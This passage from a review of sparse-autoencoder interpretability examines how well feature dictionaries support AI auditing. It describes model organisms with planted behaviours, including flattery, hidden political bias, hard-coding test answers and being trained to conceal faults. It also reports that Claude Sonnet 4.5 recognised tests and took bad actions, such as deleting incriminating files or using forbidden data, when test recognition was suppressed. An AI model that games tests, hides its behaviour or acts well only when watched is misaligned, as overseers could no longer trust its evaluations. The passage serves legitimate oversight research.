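which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $t$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the dictionary can learn a good deal within the limit.

Language models described the soft-frozen features almost as accurately as the trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). This is less surprising given that the soft-frozen encoder could still learn which texts to respond to. The frozen encoder is a better test of naming because random weights determine what triggers its features. About 30% of those features scored above 0.7, which would amount to some 22,000 well-described features in a dictionary of 73,728.

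In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. In many settings, dictionaries trained on the random models had description scores similar to those for trained models. A plausible reason is that text has its own structure, and even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time. An accurate description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

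Stricter tests can separate random features from trained ones. MIND's naming rule, for example, produced no valid names for random directions in OpenVLA. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) fits a dictionary to a model of patients' disease histories. Random features beat the trained ones on some measures of how selectively they responded to medical contexts, but they left 67% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the trained features.

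Good reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the true directions either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common directions. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

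Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, because the experiments show that several popular scores are not enough to validate a dictionary, but they do not show that trained features are as arbitrary as random ones.

### Training the same dictionary again

A dictionary is trained from random initial weights, so a simple check is to train a second one from different weights. The features come out in a different order, so they have to be paired before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They paired the features once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if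 both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this rule, two dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than those that kept only the $k$ strongest features.

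Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. In one run, a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a description score of 0.865. Its partner in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor who trained only the second dictionary would not have found the citation feature.

Overlap figures depend heavily on the matching rule, so MIND's overlap of 81 to 83% is hard to interpret without knowing its rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize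 Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose a standard measure based on the average correlation between matched features and report a score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries.

A threshold of 0.7 can also match features that differ in an important way. In the imaginary dosing policy, the merged "deterioration" feature points along $(3,1)$ and "pressure falling" points along $(1,0)$. Their cosine similarity is $3/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.95$, so they would count as the same feature, although only the first includes lactate. Such false matches are rarer in thousands of dimensions, but comparing the activity of two matched features on real inputs would reveal them.

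Two runs with different seeds may still start from the same dictionary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between two runs, and more than 99.5% of features had their best match at the same position in the list. Matching features would usually be at different positions if the runs had started from independent random dictionaries, so the two runs probably began from a common one. If so, the test shows that further training is stable, but not that a fresh start would lead to the same features.

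### More data and unreliable benchmarks

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much data a dictionary needs. They trained dictionaries on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" also requires meeting the 0.7 threshold.

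| Type of dictionary | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Two pairings giving a feature the same partner is, on its own, weak evidence that the two features respond to similar content. One feature from a small run responded to medical topics, especially cancer, and both pairings matched it with a reference feature for mathematical expressions and code.

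The overlap might rise further with more data, but it is unclear how far. Training a second dictionary from a new random start on 500 million tokens would show the highest overlap one could reasonably expect.

Benchmark scores did not reveal these differences. Reconstruction and several other scores came close to the reference with a tenth of the data or less, while the features were still changing. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking reproducibility directly whenever a conclusion depends on individual features.

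The benchmarks have problems of their own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test in a standard suite five times on one unchanged dictionary. From the standard deviation $s$ of the scores, Chanin calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise:

$$|\Delta|^{*}=t_{0.025,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s\approx3.93\,s .$$

This comes to 0.035 for probing with one feature. Korznikov and colleagues' trained dictionary differed from their best frozen one by 0.029, though they averaged over three runs, which reduces the noise.

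Repeating a test on one dictionary doesn't measure the variation between dictionaries. The causal editing score varied by only 0.001 in Chanin's repeats, but its standard deviation across Korznikov and colleagues' three trained dictionaries was 0.049. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different dictionaries, but an auditor who only reruns the test could badly underestimate the uncertainty.

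Results got worse with longer dictionary training on two tests that ablate features linked to one concept and check the effect on a classifier. Chanin advises against using either test. When Chanin compared four similar variants of a dictionary, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. On several others, the best variant was different for each of three training seeds. The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

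If a frozen random dictionary matches a trained one, the trained features may be poor, or the test may not be able to detect the difference.

### Do unique basic units exist?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries of different sizes find a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further.

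Researchers tested completeness by inserting features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others made it worse by duplicating information the smaller dictionary already had, and these could replace similar features there.

A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the feature directions of the first, split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the original feature was not a basic unit.

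The sparsity penalty favours such combined features, as it did with "deterioration". Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active. Two auditors using dictionaries of different sizes could report different features for the same activation without either making a mistake. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

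Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of basic units in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, and prove that no other dictionary can describe all activations with fewer than $K$ features per activation. A dictionary with a shorter list would sometimes need at least $2K$ features.

This rules out the "blue square" feature only if the strengths of features can vary independently. A single "blue square" feature cannot rebuild an activation with blue at 1 and square at 3. But if the two always occur in the same ratio, as falling pressure and rising lactate did in the "deterioration" example, the merged feature can represent both with one active feature instead of two. Finding the basic units therefore depends partly on how much the training data vary.

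Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts that dictionaries find the most common features first and keep them as dictionary size increases. The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data.

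These results are good evidence that some features do not depend on arbitrary choices. However, 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. An auditor who uses a large dictionary to look for something rare will mostly read features that this test does not cover.

### When a feature stays silent

Researchers usually name a feature based on inputs that activate it, but those inputs don't show how often the feature fails to activate on similar ones. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activate a feature and asked it for ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

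In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts do not explain these misses, because blinded human raters found 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. The test excluded about four fifths of the sampled features, many because they were too rare, so sensitivity across the whole dictionary may be lower.

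One cause is competition between features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active in GPT-2 dictionaries that keep only the $k$ strongest features. For rare features, sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.497 at $k=128$, while dictionary size made little difference.

Allowing more active features makes them less dependable because the extra places go to features with weak, nearly equal scores, which a small change in wording can reorder. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so the dictionary with the best reconstruction could be one whose features drop out more often. Huang and colleagues raised the sensitivity of rare features by about 9 percentage points by training them to keep their scores above those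 of competing features.

Missed features matter most when an audit reports that nothing was found. Suppose an auditor suspects that the dosing policy uses a patient's type of insurance, and puts the probability at 10%. No feature for insurance is active. If the audit would have detected such a fault with probability $s$, and never raises a false alarm, the remaining probability is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{0.1\,(1-s)}{0.1\,(1-s)+0.9}.$$

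If there is a 50% chance that the dictionary has a suitable feature and a 50% chance that it responds, $s$ is 0.25 and the probability falls only from 10% to 7.7%. With $s=0.95$ it would fall to 0.6%. Checking more patients would not help if the dictionary has no feature for insurance.

Serious faults are often rare, and dictionaries tend to miss rare features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. A dictionary can therefore be fairly reliable for auditing common behaviour but not for auditing unusual failures.

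### Unstable features in a stable space

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little damage to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The descriptions of unstable features were also more often about word fragments, like those of some supposed reasoning features. So an audit that concentrates on features with large effects may be more reproducible than one would expect from the overlap figures.

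The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. For example, one run might learn the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another

$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,\tfrac13\right),\quad\left(-\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right),\quad\left(\tfrac13,-\tfrac23,\tfrac23\right).$$

No feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so the overlap at a threshold of 0.7 is zero. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so ablating the whole space would have the same effect with either set, but ablating a single feature would not. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this kind of instability in artificial data, though they do not claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

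A failure alarm only has to work on new cases, so it doesn't matter if another dictionary would have divided up the same information differently. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a full list of what the model uses. But to attribute a dose to one named feature in a report, an auditor has to show that the feature is more than one of many possible choices. Korznikov and colleagues make the same objection, since researchers usually name and steer features one at a time.

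Repeated training can also expose problems that don't show up in description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features recurred between runs, although the descriptions could still score well. But recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is right. If the patient records favour the merged "deterioration" feature, every training run may find it.

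### Controls for an audit report

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data and comparing each score separately, without a single pass mark. A fuller set of controls for the dosing policy could be:

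| Control | Result to report |
|---|---|
| Dictionaries with frozen random parts | Each score beside that of the trained dictionary, and how many features pass the naming test |
| A dictionary for an untrained copy of the policy | How many features pass the same naming test |
| Dictionaries from new random starts | How often each feature named in the audit recurs, and the matching rule |
| A smaller and a larger dictionary | Whether each named feature survives, splits or merges |
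| Patient records with the same meaning in a different form | How often each named feature stays active |
| Records known to contain the suspected problem | The detection rate behind any finding of "nothing found" |

The extra training is practical for small models. Korznikov and colleagues trained each dictionary in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so three frozen baselines and two new random starts would take about 60 hours. Metzger and colleagues give 500 to 3,000 hours per dictionary for large language models, so the same five would take 2,500 to 15,000 hours. An auditor without that much computing time could train one more dictionary and check only the features on which the report's conclusions depend.

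## Whether feature access helps an auditor find planted behaviour

Researchers need models with known faults to measure how often an audit misses one. They make such a model, called a model organism, by training an unwanted behaviour into an ordinary model. They then give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. If auditors with access to a dictionary's features find the behaviour more often than auditors without access, the features have improved oversight.

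### The models and the investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. All of them play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one behaviour is flattering every user, and another is quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third is responding to programming problems that have no solution with code that just returns the answers the tests expect. Many of the models admitted to their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess.

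Four models share each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving that way. In each pair, one model had stronger training against confessing than the other.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model and give it instructions. The 13 configurations were chat alone and chat with one of 12 additional tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target model.

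This scoring is generous because a list with nine false accusations and one correct one counts as a full success. An agent that put "flatters the user" on every list would succeed in 7% of runs without asking any questions. Every target also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

### How the tool chose features

The company Goodfire had fitted the sparse autoencoder to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues prepared its output in four steps.

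1. They ran the target model on 50 fixed, general prompts of the kind an investigator might ask, and recorded the activations at layer 50.
2. At each token, they kept the 50 most strongly active features, along with their names.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features that concerned only syntax or other low-level patterns.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, from 0 to 1. The researchers dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.

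The agent got the resulting list by calling the tool, but the tool took no input, so the agent could not use it to check which features were active during a suspicious answer. This seriously limits its use for finding behaviours that appear only in special circumstances. For instance, one of the 14 behaviours is building exploitable flaws into reward functions, and a model may show no sign of it when answering a general question about its goals.

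The raw output was too long and noisy for an agent to use, so it had to be filtered, but each filtering step can discard something important. A strongly active feature may have little effect on the model's behaviour, as OpenAI's steering experiments showed, and a weaker feature may matter more. The last filter can also remove a token where one revealing feature is active among several unrelated ones.

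### Chat alone did about as well

The table shows the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report for nine of the configurations. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. A helper model can write up to 100 varied inputs for each method, so that the agent doesn't have to.

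| Tool added to chat | Reads or changes internals | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Prefilling with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper | No | 53.2% |
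| Text completion with a helper | No | 58.0% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Some other internal tools did better, especially activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, these tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone.

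If all 896 runs were independent, each success rate would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The true margin is larger because runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. With chat alone, for example, the agent found a behaviour involving animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Small differences between tools may therefore be due to chance, but the 22.5-point gap between chat alone and the best tool is probably not.

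However, the best tool's lead depends heavily on how the models were trained. Text completion with a helper succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may write another one when asked to continue a text. Accidental faults don't usually come with such documents, so the tool would probably do worse on them.

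### A hidden dislike of AI regulation

Features did help with one model, which expresses scepticism about AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. The tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, and the agent followed these up by asking about AI policy until the bias became clear.

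In a single comparison, a difference this large between two sets of 16 runs would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case from 56 models to illustrate how a tool can help, and a few large differences are to be expected among that many models. The match between the features and the behaviour is better evidence that the tool caused the difference. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how much the tool helps.

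Other tools benefited from the same tuning and did better than the features. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, and prefilling and text completion with a helper each did so in 15. An auditor with any of these tools would have had little need for the features.

### Why relevant evidence did not lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output pointed towards it. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

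Agents used their tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. The underlying methods were the same with and without a helper, so much of the improvement in the table comes from having another model apply them.

Misleading output also drew agents away from approaches that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them spent their questions on ideas taken from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, which agents then investigated.

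Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out an unknown behaviour from the evidence. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder features included one named "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This is a good clue for anyone who already knows about the cheating, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the model was writing code to fit the tests.

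Suppose an agent can think of 1,000 specific faults, 50 of which involve programming. A feature that points to programming narrows the search from 1,000 to 50, so a judge who knows the answer would call it strong evidence. But if the agent gets ten guesses and can't narrow the list further, it will include the right fault only one time in five. To do better, it has to give the model programming problems designed to tell the 50 faults apart, including some that can't be solved.

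A tool could avoid this difficulty by producing the hypothesis itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its learned behaviours in words. Agents with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on an earlier version of AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or changes the model's internals. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected an error in the training data and retrained the affected models. Still, they suggest that an auditor can benefit from access to a model's parameters when that access produces a statement to test instead of a list of topics.

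### Would a better investigator help?

Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might have understood the programming clue. All the main results come from one base model. The researchers also planted each behaviour with narrow training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. Faults that emerge gradually in ordinary training may be harder to detect.

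The auditor had a simpler task in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A rule for buying a car, for instance, might use two of ten listed facts, such as the car's colour and horsepower. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than Haiku, saw ten decisions and tried to work out the rule. Another model then used GPT-5.1's answer to predict further decisions, and the table shows how often those predictions were right. The researchers had trained one group of models to give false reasons for their decisions.

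| Extra information | Models that give no reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related attribution method | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The features contained little useful evidence here. Zhong and colleagues measured how well each tool's scores separated the facts that a rule used from those it ignored. Both attribution methods had an AUROC above 0.79, while the features had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Even a more skilled investigator could not have recovered the rule from them. The features mostly showed what the input was about, whereas gradients measure how the decision responds to the input.

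Zhong and colleagues ranked the features for the table by gradient, so choosing them by activation strength cannot explain this failure. But the study's dictionary was fitted to the model before the hidden rules were trained into it, so the result does not show that features are useless in general. A dictionary fitted to the altered models might have captured more.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`, it misstated the range of possible outputs in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had apparently caused the error.

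The auditor in this study, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could make five requests, each showing the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens. Neither feature lookup nor two other tools for reading activations improved its predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did no better with the tools than without them. Claude Fable 5 then spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help either.

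These results make it less likely that AuditBench found little benefit only because its investigator was weak. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that planted behaviours can be easier to detect because they often show up as a topic that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as AI regulation in an answer about the model's goals. When the cause is already in the prompt, as with the names `max` and `min`, the features mostly repeat what the auditor can read there. A list of active features also cannot show that one item caused another.

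Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a fault, though, and anyone with access to the model could make the edit and observe the effect. Karvonen and colleagues use the prediction task as a stand-in for cases that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it classified its input as a possible test.

A third study is closer to the imaginary dosing policy. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in research models that answer medical questions. One bias led a model to choose low drug doses for Asian patients, another to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and a third to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. An auditing agent investigated 163 of these models, and a judge scored its conclusions from 1 to 5.

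Features improved the scores for the racial bias, as did the other two internal tools, but this bias was already the easiest to find by reading the models' answers. When a model gave a biased answer, its written reasoning mentioned the relevant attribute 79% of the time for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. On the age bias, where an auditor most needed help, the internal tools tended to make the results worse. In one case, steering caused the model to mention lithium, which was not in the patient's record. The auditor spent an entire run testing whether the model was biased towards prescribing lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

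Wang, Bau and Wallace found that success also depended on how well the training that planted the behaviour had preserved the model's other abilities, although the direction of the effect differed between biases. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that results vary greatly with the training method. Its main comparison leaves out sparse autoencoders because their output on unrelated prompts was too noisy. Auditing tools therefore need to be tested on models trained in several ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls making internal tools useful to automated investigators an open challenge.

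The auditor could not ablate or steer individual features in any of these studies. Karvonen and colleagues ruled this out because it would have nearly given away the answer. An agent that could switch off the programming feature and watch how the model's code changed might learn more than one that could only read the feature's name. The results so far are evidence against only one use of a dictionary, which is giving an auditor a list of named features.

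### What human analysts did with features

People might use features better than an agent does. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a language model. The teams had several tools, so their success does not show how much the features contributed.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, an interactive tool for examining text classifiers. They tried it on a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features, too many to read one by one, so SAEfarer ranks them by how the model performs on the articles that activate them. For instance, a user could find the features most often active when the model mistakes a technology article for a business one.

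Five PhD students who work on interpretability each explored the classifier for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful but wanted to read whole articles instead of short excerpts. Without the full text, they could not tell whether some apparent errors were the model's mistakes or labelling errors in the data. Several also doubted the quality of the dictionary, partly because they could not reproduce the behaviour of some features with their own test sentences.

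The study measured the students' impressions of the tool, not whether their findings were correct. Their average rating was 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which corresponds to "good". But the classifier had no planted fault to find, and nobody did the same task without the features. The rankings also show only that a feature and an error occur together, not that one causes the other. Kerrigan and colleagues could test oversight by training a known error into the classifier and counting how many people find it with and without the tool.

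In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured whether people's judgements about features were correct, not whether people could find faults in a model. Three interpretability researchers used the system to assess all 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B. They judged whether each feature's machine-written explanations were good and, if not, what had gone wrong. For example, a feature might be active on unrelated texts, or the explanations might miss a shared spelling pattern. Each researcher labelled between 138 and 168 items by hand in about two hours, and a classifier trained on these labels assessed the rest.

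Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one member of the team had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of five categories and averages the five values; 1 is perfect.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One researcher with a classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
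| One researcher, hand-labelled features only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One researcher, classifier's labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three researchers combined | 0.62 |

Reading features by hand clearly helped, but the classifier did not reliably extend those readings to other features. The reference set contains only features that at least one researcher had labelled by hand, so the combined score of 0.62 does not describe the whole dictionary. For the other 16,000 or so features, the group still depended on the classifiers. The reference labels also reflect one person's reading of the categories.

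Automatic scoring and the researchers' sessions differed most on features that are active on unrelated texts. Automatic scoring identified only 10% of these and passed 58% as well explained, while the sessions identified 67 to 87%. In all three sessions, this was the most common problem, affecting an estimated 43 to 46% of the dictionary, although most of that estimate comes from the unreliable classifier labels. If the dictionary in AuditBench had a similar share of such features, many of the feature names its agent read would have been misleading.

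Machine-written explanations can also influence the people who check them. One researcher read the explanations before looking at the texts that activate each feature, and later changed three labels from "needs revision" to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. At least one change may have been right, since the texts did express the idea of something missing, but with different words, such as "citation omitted". The two researchers who looked at the texts first made no such changes, and Kim and colleagues recommend that order.

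## Internal features in the release assessments of Claude models

When a developer prepares a model for release, nobody has planted a fault in it or knows whether it has one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the long report that accompanied the model, was the company's first to use internal features to look for such faults. Unlike most of the systems described so far, the Claude models are deployed policies, although many of the experiments used earlier versions of them. OpenAI used similar tools to trace misaligned answers, but the published accounts do not connect that work to a release decision.

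### A model that noticed the tests

Anthropic examined Sonnet 4.5's internals because one test suite gave an ambiguous result. The suite had 100 invented situations, called honeypots, that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files during a gap in logging. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in over 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, it might behave worse in real use.

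The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through its later training. They then looked for the features whose average activity had risen most between an early snapshot and the final model. A language model named most of the features, and the researchers wrote the names of the most interesting ones themselves. Four stood out:

- "fake or suspicious content", which is active on false statements and makes words such as "fraud" more likely;
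- "fictional content and entities";
- "machine-generated text", which is active on boilerplate and nonsense;
- "rationalism and AI safety", which is active on discussions of AI risk.

On the honeypots, the feature for "fake or suspicious content" rose more than any other. The researchers measured this on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about being tested cannot explain the increase. But the ten features that rose most also included features for word fragments, JavaScript code and the punctuation of data files. The researchers picked the four features for their meaning, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise tests.

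None of the four feature names means "this is a test" either. Honeypots contain fraud and suspicious emails, so the first feature might be responding to wrongdoing in the story. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions could mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, but considers this unlikely because the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics. That argument is stronger for the fiction feature than for one that promotes the word "fraud".

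Another method, which needs no dictionary, pointed the same way. Logit diff amplification exaggerates whatever changed between two versions of a model. It generates text from the scores

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\ell$ is the score that a version gives to each possible next token. Suppose the older model would call a situation a test with a probability of 0.7% (log-odds of −5) and the newer one with 4.7% (log-odds of −3). With $\alpha=1$ the log-odds become $-3+2=-1$, a probability of 27%. When the researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its answers.

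### Suppressing test recognition

To find out whether recognising a test affected behaviour, Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 against 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features (the four above and six others, such as "living in a simulation or dream"). The other four were contrastive vectors, which are computed from pairs of prompts. One, for example, was the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation for "The following is a real scenario".

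| Test | Normal model mentions a test | Bad actions, normal model | Bad actions, most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

As a control, the researchers steered the model against ten random features on the honeypots, at the same strength as the named features. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no bad actions. If they tested each random feature on all 100 honeypots, that is none in 1,000 attempts, so a rate of eight or nine in 100 is unlikely to come from chance or general damage from steering. But most of the 14 directions produced rates between 0 and 5%, and a single bad action in 100 is very weak evidence of an effect. The control also didn't match the strength of the contrastive vectors, whose lengths varied.

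Without steering, the older Sonnet 4 took bad actions in about 11% of the honeypots, so the most effective suppression brought back roughly three quarters of the difference between the two models. On research sabotage, where Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, suppression brought back only a small part of the difference. Recognising tests may therefore explain much of the improvement on the honeypots and little of it on research sabotage, but these shares are rough because Sonnet 4 may have recognised some tests too.

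The features had larger effects in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. With some directions suppressed, that snapshot took bad actions on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

In longer conversations run by an AI auditor, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour, well beyond the effect of random features. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". Normally it left the data alone. With the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that this violated the rules, so in this case at least, suppression had not removed its ability to identify wrongdoing. In another case, with a contrastive vector suppressed, the model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning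 about whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether the four features predicted behaviour without steering. They sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, because the final model mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted bad actions only slightly better than chance, and their activity on the prompts alone was an even weaker predictor. The features therefore explain little of the variation between answers, although they could still affect the average rate of good behaviour.

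Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 avoids bad behaviour partly because it recognises tests. The company adds that this need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles. The outside reviewer Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also doubts that test recognition is the main reason for the better results, but relies on behavioural evidence. The model improved even in tests where it lacked the context to recognise the test.

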